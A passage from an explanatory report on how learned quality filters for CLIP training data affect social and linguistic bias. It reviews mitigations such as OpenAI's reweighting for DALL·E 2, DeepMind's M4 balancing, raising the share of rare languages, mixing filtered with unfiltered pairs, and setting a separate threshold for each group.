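Researchers could test this step without training another CLIP model. They could connect the DFN and DataComp versions of ViT-B/16, the closest match in the OpenCLIP list, to the same language model and train each combination several times. The results would show whether the difference in the encoders' training data still measurably affects captions and answers. They would not show whether anyone is harmed, which also depends on how people use the output. A skewed ranking of portraits matters more when a recruiter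 uses it to choose candidates than when a designer uses it to find a stock photo.

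## What changes to the curation pipeline have achieved

Developers can try to correct a filter's side effects while still filtering. The evidence for these methods is uneven, and one is only a proposal.

| Change | What researchers have measured | Tested with a learned quality filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting the data after filtering | Word frequencies and sample images | No, only with a safety filter |
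| Balancing gender and occupations | Gender bias and accuracy | Yes |
| Adding weight to rare languages | Accuracy by language and region, male default | No, the data had no quality filter |
| Balancing by a list of concepts | Accuracy and bias of finished models | Only as an alternative to one |
| Mixing filtered and unfiltered pairs | Accuracy | Yes |
| Separate thresholds for each group | Nothing yet for groups of people | No |

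### Reweighting after a safety filter

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company prepared data for its 2022 image generator. OpenAI trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images and removed about 5% of a collection of several hundred million. It set strict thresholds, so most of the removed images were harmless.

To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, with the same settings. Given the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on unfiltered data produced more images of men than women, and the one trained on filtered data produced almost only men. Filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" in captions by 14% and of "man" by 6%. OpenAI suggests that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers may have been biased. This is good evidence that a learned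 filter can change the gender balance of a model's output, although these classifiers filtered images by their content rather than by how well captions matched them.

OpenAI then reweighted the remaining images:

1. It drew equal numbers of images from the filtered and unfiltered datasets.
2. It trained a simple classifier, using CLIP vectors, to guess which dataset each image came from.
3. It used the classifier's estimates to give each remaining image a weight, and multiplied the image's influence on training by that weight.

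weight = P(unfiltered | image) ÷ P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives an 80% chance that an image came from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, and the generator learns from the image as if it had appeared four times. OpenAI kept the classifier weak so that it would learn which broad kinds of picture had become rarer instead of copying the filter's exact decisions.

After reweighting, one of the words "woman" and "man" was 1% less common than before filtering, and the other was 1% more common. OpenAI's post lists the words in an inconsistent order, so it isn't clear which became more common. Either way, the ratio of "woman" to "man" was within about 2% of its original value, whereas filtering alone had lowered it by about 9%. The post gives no figures for image quality after reweighting, so it isn't known whether quality fell.

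The method is meant only to restore the balance of the unfiltered data, in which most CEOs may still be men. It also can't bring back discarded pictures, only repeat similar ones that remain. This matters more for a filter like the DFN, which discards 85% of the pool. OpenAI did not test the method on a filter of that kind.

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexual content, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). OpenAI says that this enlarged the training set and reduced the bias against generating women, but gives no figures. By default, the people in DALL·E 3's images still tended to look White, young and female, so OpenAI also had ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to describe a wider range of people.

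### Balancing groups and associations

In *CLIP the Bias*, a Google DeepMind team introduced a method called Multi-Modal Moment Matching, or M4, which balances both how often groups appear and what they appear with. Software first labels the perceived gender and occupation in each image and caption. M4 then gives each pair a weight, q, that satisfies two conditions as closely as possible. Here s is 1 if the pair shows a woman and 0 if it doesn't, y is 1 if it shows a given occupation, and π is the target share of women:

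average of q(s − π) = 0

average of q(s − π)y = 0

The first condition sets women's share of the whole dataset to π, and the second sets their share within the occupation to π. M4 changes the weights as little as possible, then uses each pair's weight as the probability of keeping it.

Suppose a dataset has 300 pictures of men, 30 of them captioned "doctor", and 300 of women, 10 of them captioned "doctor". Removing 20 pictures of male doctors and 20 pictures of women with other captions leaves 280 pictures of each gender, with 10 doctors in each group. The result satisfies both conditions for a target of 50%, but balancing has discarded two-thirds of the pictures of male doctors and added none of female doctors. In the team's experiments, balancing removed about 10% of the data.

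The team trained more than 150 models to test the method. Balancing reduced both representation and association bias, but changes that helped with one did not always help with the other. Even after balancing, a model might link pilots with men because cockpits resemble machinery, which other captions link with men. The team therefore also balanced gender against related items such as computers and briefcases. This further reduced the models' default preference for one gender but made balancing less effective against occupational stereotypes, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy so many conditions at once.

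The timing of balancing also mattered. A model's default preference depended heavily on the last data it saw, even when that data made up only the final 10% of training. Its occupational stereotypes depended instead on the share of training that used balanced data, so the team recommends balancing from the start.

On minimally filtered data, balancing improved image classification but made retrieval worse. The team traced this to the removal of pictures of people, who appear in few ImageNet pictures but in more than 40% of COCO's. The retrieval cost disappeared in a later test with SigLIP models, for which the team had also used pretrained models to discard pairs whose captions fitted poorly:

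| Test, in % or percentage points | Learned filter only | Learned filter and balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Largest occupational gender gap, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Largest occupational gender gap, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Largest occupational gender gap, MIAP (everyday scenes) | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.0 | 77.5 |
| COCO, right caption in the top five | 86.0 | 87.1 |
| COCO, right image in the top five | 73.4 | 73.7 |

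To measure the gender gap, the team showed the model one man and one woman and asked which was, for instance, the nurse. A gap of 38.8 points means that the model chose one gender about 69% of the time and the other 31%. Balancing changed this to about 65% and 35%, so the worst stereotype weakened but remained strong.

This is the best evidence so far that developers can keep a learned filter and reduce gender bias without losing accuracy. It doesn't show whether the filter had increased the bias, because the team trained both models on filtered data. The team also changed the filter, the model type and the amount of training at the same time, so any of these could explain why retrieval no longer got worse.

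Google DeepMind has since applied the method to the training data for *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025), a major release of models with up to a billion parameters in the image encoder. Its ViT-B/16 reached 78.2% on ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for the original SigLIP at the same size and image resolution. SigLIP 2 also added several new training objectives, so the gain shows only that balancing is compatible with high accuracy.

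For their smallest models, Tschannen and colleagues added a final stage in which a larger model helps choose the most useful examples from each batch. A learned selector that runs after balancing could bring back some of the skew, so developers would need to check the data the model is finally trained on.

### Raising the share of rare languages

Wang and colleagues tested a simpler form of balancing on their raw web data. Seven languages (Bengali, Filipino, Hebrew, Hindi, Maori, Swahili and Telugu) together made up only 0.8% of it. The team raised each of them to 1% and filled the other 93% with the original mix. These are the error rates of a ViT-L model trained on the 100-billion-pair dataset, except in the last row:

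| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval in the seven languages | 75.0 | 70.1 |
| Retrieval in more common languages | 45.4 | 45.8 |
| Standard Western-centric tests | 26.9 | 27.6 |
| GeoDE, guess the country | 57.9 | 53.3 |
| GeoDE, name the object, Africa | 6.6 | 7.5 |
| Male default, points above 50% | 35.5 | 32.7 |

Retrieval improved considerably in the seven languages, while results elsewhere got slightly worse. Rebalancing also helped more than collecting more data. With 10 billion pairs, it lowered the error in these languages from 77.1% to 72.0%, while a tenfold increase in data without rebalancing lowered it only to 75.0%.

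The gains varied by language. The error rate for finding the right caption for an image fell from 79.5% to 65.8% for Swahili but did not improve for Hindi, which started with the largest share of the data among the seven languages. Maori made up about 0.001% of the data, or roughly a million pairs, so training had to repeat each one about a thousand times. Even then, the model failed to find the right image for 96% of Maori captions.

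Better language coverage did not help the model name everyday objects in English. On GeoDE, the error rose slightly in all six regions, with the largest rise in Africa. Each result comes from a single model, so these small increases could be chance, but they are no evidence that adding captions in a language such as Swahili helps a model recognise African objects when the labels are in English.

The experiment also doesn't show whether rebalancing can repair the effects of a learned filter, since no quality filter was applied to the data. If a developer raised the share of Swahili and then applied a filter trained mainly on English, the filter might discard much of the added text. Rebalancing after filtering would avoid this, but it would work only if enough Swahili pairs survived the filter.

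Tschannen and colleagues chose a mix of 90% pairs from English web pages and 10% from pages in other languages. One of their models scored 83.4% on ImageNet and found the right caption 57.5% of the time across 36 languages. An earlier multilingual SigLIP of the same size did better across languages, at 62.8%, but worse on ImageNet, at 80.8%. The newer training objectives may account for part of the difference.

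### Balancing by a list of concepts

MetaCLIP's limit on image-text pairs per concept prevents common subjects from crowding out rare ones, but it doesn't balance the people shown within a concept. If 80% of the pictures captioned "nurse" show women, about 80% of a random sample of 20,000 will too. The limit should therefore leave that stereotype roughly as strong as it was on the web, whereas a learned filter could strengthen or weaken it.

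MetaCLIP had a much lower coefficient than the DFN in the 131-model comparison, although that result has the weaknesses already discussed. The tests by Sarridis and colleagues allow another comparison, based on each model's accuracy for the group it handles worst. One is the hair-colour test described earlier. The other asks whether a vehicle is a city car or a country car when the background and nearby objects may be misleading, so it doesn't involve people at all. The table gives the average for each dataset's models:

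| Training data | Main selection method | Hair colour, worst group | Cars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaCLIP, 400 million | Concept list | 74.7% | 47.5% |
| OpenAI, 400 million | Word list | 70.6% | 48.7% |
| LAION, 400 million | CLIP score | 79.0% | 60.3% |
| MetaCLIP 2, 2.5 billion | Concept lists in many languages | 84.2% | 49.7% |
| MetaCLIP, 5.4 billion | Concept list | 72.3% | 70.2% |
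| DFN-2B | Data filtering network | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| DFN-5B | Data filtering network | 86.2% | 77.0% |

Neither test clearly favours lists or learned filters. On the car test, three of the four datasets selected with a list did worse than every learned-filter dataset in the table, but the fourth, the 5.4-billion-pair MetaCLIP dataset, did better than LAION and DFN-2B. The averages are also unreliable, because models trained on the same data can score very differently. Two MetaCLIP 2 models that differ only in size scored 76.8% and 31.2% on the car test.

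Sarridis and colleagues attribute a 25-point gap on the car test to curation alone. They compare DFNDR-2B, which is based on DFN data, with CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they describe as unfiltered. But the DFNDR-2B models also learned from teacher models and synthetic captions. CommonCrawl-2.5B may be MetaCLIP's balanced dataset, which has the same source and size. If so, the gap is between two kinds of curation, rather than between curated and unfiltered data.

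Concept balancing appears to lower accuracy on standard benchmarks. In a comparison by Tschannen and colleagues, a MetaCLIP ViT-L/14 scored 79.2% on ImageNet and the DFN version scored 82.2%. On ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and settings, they scored 74.6% and 74.8%. Tschannen and colleagues point out that the DFN's developers had fine-tuned their filter on ImageNet, which could explain why its advantage was larger there.

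### Mixing filtered and unfiltered pairs

Nicolicioiu and colleagues return the discarded pairs to the training data and give the selected ones double weight. They trained small models on DataComp's smallest pool for about nine passes, three times for each method:

| Training data | ImageNet | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 9.0% | 19.0% |
| Top 30% by OpenAI's CLIP | 7.3% | 17.3% |
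| The same top 30%, mixed with all pairs | 9.8% | 19.6% |
| Final mix selected by the team's own model | 9.9% | 19.7% |

On ImageNet, the mixes clearly beat both the full pool and the filtered data alone. The averages varied by about a point between runs, so the gains in the averages could be chance. Filtered data alone did worst partly because the model saw each of its pairs about 30 times. With a shorter training run, filtered data alone gave the best results.

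The team did not measure social bias, but we can calculate how mixing would affect the make-up of the data. A group's weight in the mix is 1 plus its pass rate. In Hong and colleagues' audit, a CLIP-score filter kept 48% of English captions and about 20% of the rest. With a hard threshold, a non-English caption is 0.42 times as likely as an English one to be in the training data. In a mix, its weight is 0.81 times that of an English caption (1.20 / 1.48). The non-English share, 64.5% before filtering, would fall to about 60% with mixing and 43% with a hard threshold.

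Mixing would soften any other gap in pass rates in the same way, without group labels. The drawback is that the model also trains on every mismatched caption in the pool. This drawback may matter more with larger pools, because a developer with billions of good pairs has less reason to repeat them and so less need for the rest of the pool. Nicolicioiu and colleagues tested pools of up to 128 million pairs.

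They expect mixing to reduce, but not eliminate, the tendency of a self-filtering model to confirm what it has already learned.

### Separate thresholds for each group

A developer could also set a separate score threshold, t, for each group, g, so that every group has the same pass rate, p:

share of group g's pairs with a score of at least t(g) = p

In the earlier illustration, where one group's average score was 0.2 standard deviations lower, lowering that group's threshold by the same amount would equalise the pass rates. The developers of LAION-5B used a lower threshold for non-English captions than for English ones, though not to equalise pass rates. Nicolicioiu and colleagues suggest setting different thresholds for different subgroups to maintain diversity. Setting different thresholds for groups of people appears to be untested.

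Keeping the same share of each group's image-text pairs would help if the groups' captions were equally accurate and the network underrated one group, because a lower threshold for that group would recover good pairs. It would work less well if the group scored lower because its captions were less accurate. For example, if captions were accurate for 40% of one group's pairs and 20% of another's, and a developer kept 30% of each, a third of the second group's selected pairs would have the wrong caption even if the network ranked every accurate pair first.

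Developers could instead aim to keep the same share of each group's accurate captions. This would avoid admitting wrong captions just to meet a quota, but people would first have to check a sample of captions from every group for accuracy.

Both versions need group labels, which are often wrong. Hong and colleagues' labelling method, for example, was much less accurate for Latina women than for people overall. Thresholds based on such labels would work worst for the groups the software mislabels most often. Many people also dispute whether software should assign race or gender from appearance. Sexual orientation is harder still to label, because a photograph rarely reveals it.

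The choice of groups also matters, because one threshold for all women would leave the gap that Hong and colleagues found between younger and older women. Equal pass rates would not prevent stereotypes either, as the earlier example of nurses and engineers shows.

### Documenting and justifying filters

Hong and colleagues make several recommendations for developers, none of which they tested. They propose designing filters to include representative, non-stereotypical data about marginalised groups, but leave open how. They also want anyone who proposes a filter to explain what "quality" means and why the chosen benchmarks are the right measure of it. DataComp's benchmarks, for example, mainly test object recognition.

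They recommend that developers build on their methods to test each new filter for bias, and keep datasets open to outside audits. Their method mainly compares pass rates, though they don't specifically ask developers to publish tables of them. A developer could report pass rates by language, identity word and type of website, along with the filter's threshold and overall pass rate.

Some of this would take little work. OpenAI needed only a few minutes to count selected words in hundreds of millions of captions before and after filtering, and the counts were enough to reveal the gap between "woman" and "man". Labelling faces takes more work and raises the problems already described.

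Hong and colleagues also suggest removing pairs from websites that an outside service classifies as unsafe for work, because CommonPool's own safety filters missed a lot of sexual text. Given OpenAI's experience, it would be worth checking how this step affects the number of pictures of women.

### Whether to keep learned filters

One argument against learned filters is that outsiders know little about them. Hong and colleagues "strongly caution" against using OpenAI's CLIP to build future datasets. They note that CLIP's training data is unreleased and that CLIP's documentation puts any deployed use out of scope.

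Filtering may also discard variety that more training can't replace. Wang and colleagues trained one ViT-L for one pass over 100 billion raw pairs, and another for ten passes over a random tenth of them. Both runs used the same amount of computation, but the first model guessed the location of Dollar Street pictures correctly 41.7% of the time and the second 35.9%. A learned filter that keeps a tenth of a pool would lose variety through the smaller size alone, and any preference for Western pictures would add to the loss.

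Even critics of filtering don't propose training on everything. The least filtered dataset in *No Filter*, by Pouget and colleagues, still excludes sensitive and personal information. Raw data also has biases, such as the strong male default that Wang and colleagues found at every dataset size. And dropping filters would give up the large accuracy gains seen in DataComp.

Sarridis and colleagues argue for keeping curated data and adding tests for bias. Only six of their 194 models ranked in the top 20 on both the hair-colour and car tests, and one of the six was trained on DFN-5B. They also found that ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to performance on the harder car test, where its rank correlation with worst-group accuracy was 0.27, compared with 0.68 for hair colour. They therefore recommend that developers routinely use benchmarks with several misleading cues at once.

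Hong and colleagues object to CLIP as a filter, but they see promise in extending the DFN approach with tests of bias in the trained models. Developers already train a model on the data each candidate filter selects to measure accuracy, so adding these tests would take little extra work. The difficulty is deciding which tests to rely on. In the DeepMind experiment, developers testing for the male default would have chosen the CLIP filter over a random English sample, but those testing geographic knowledge would have rejected it.
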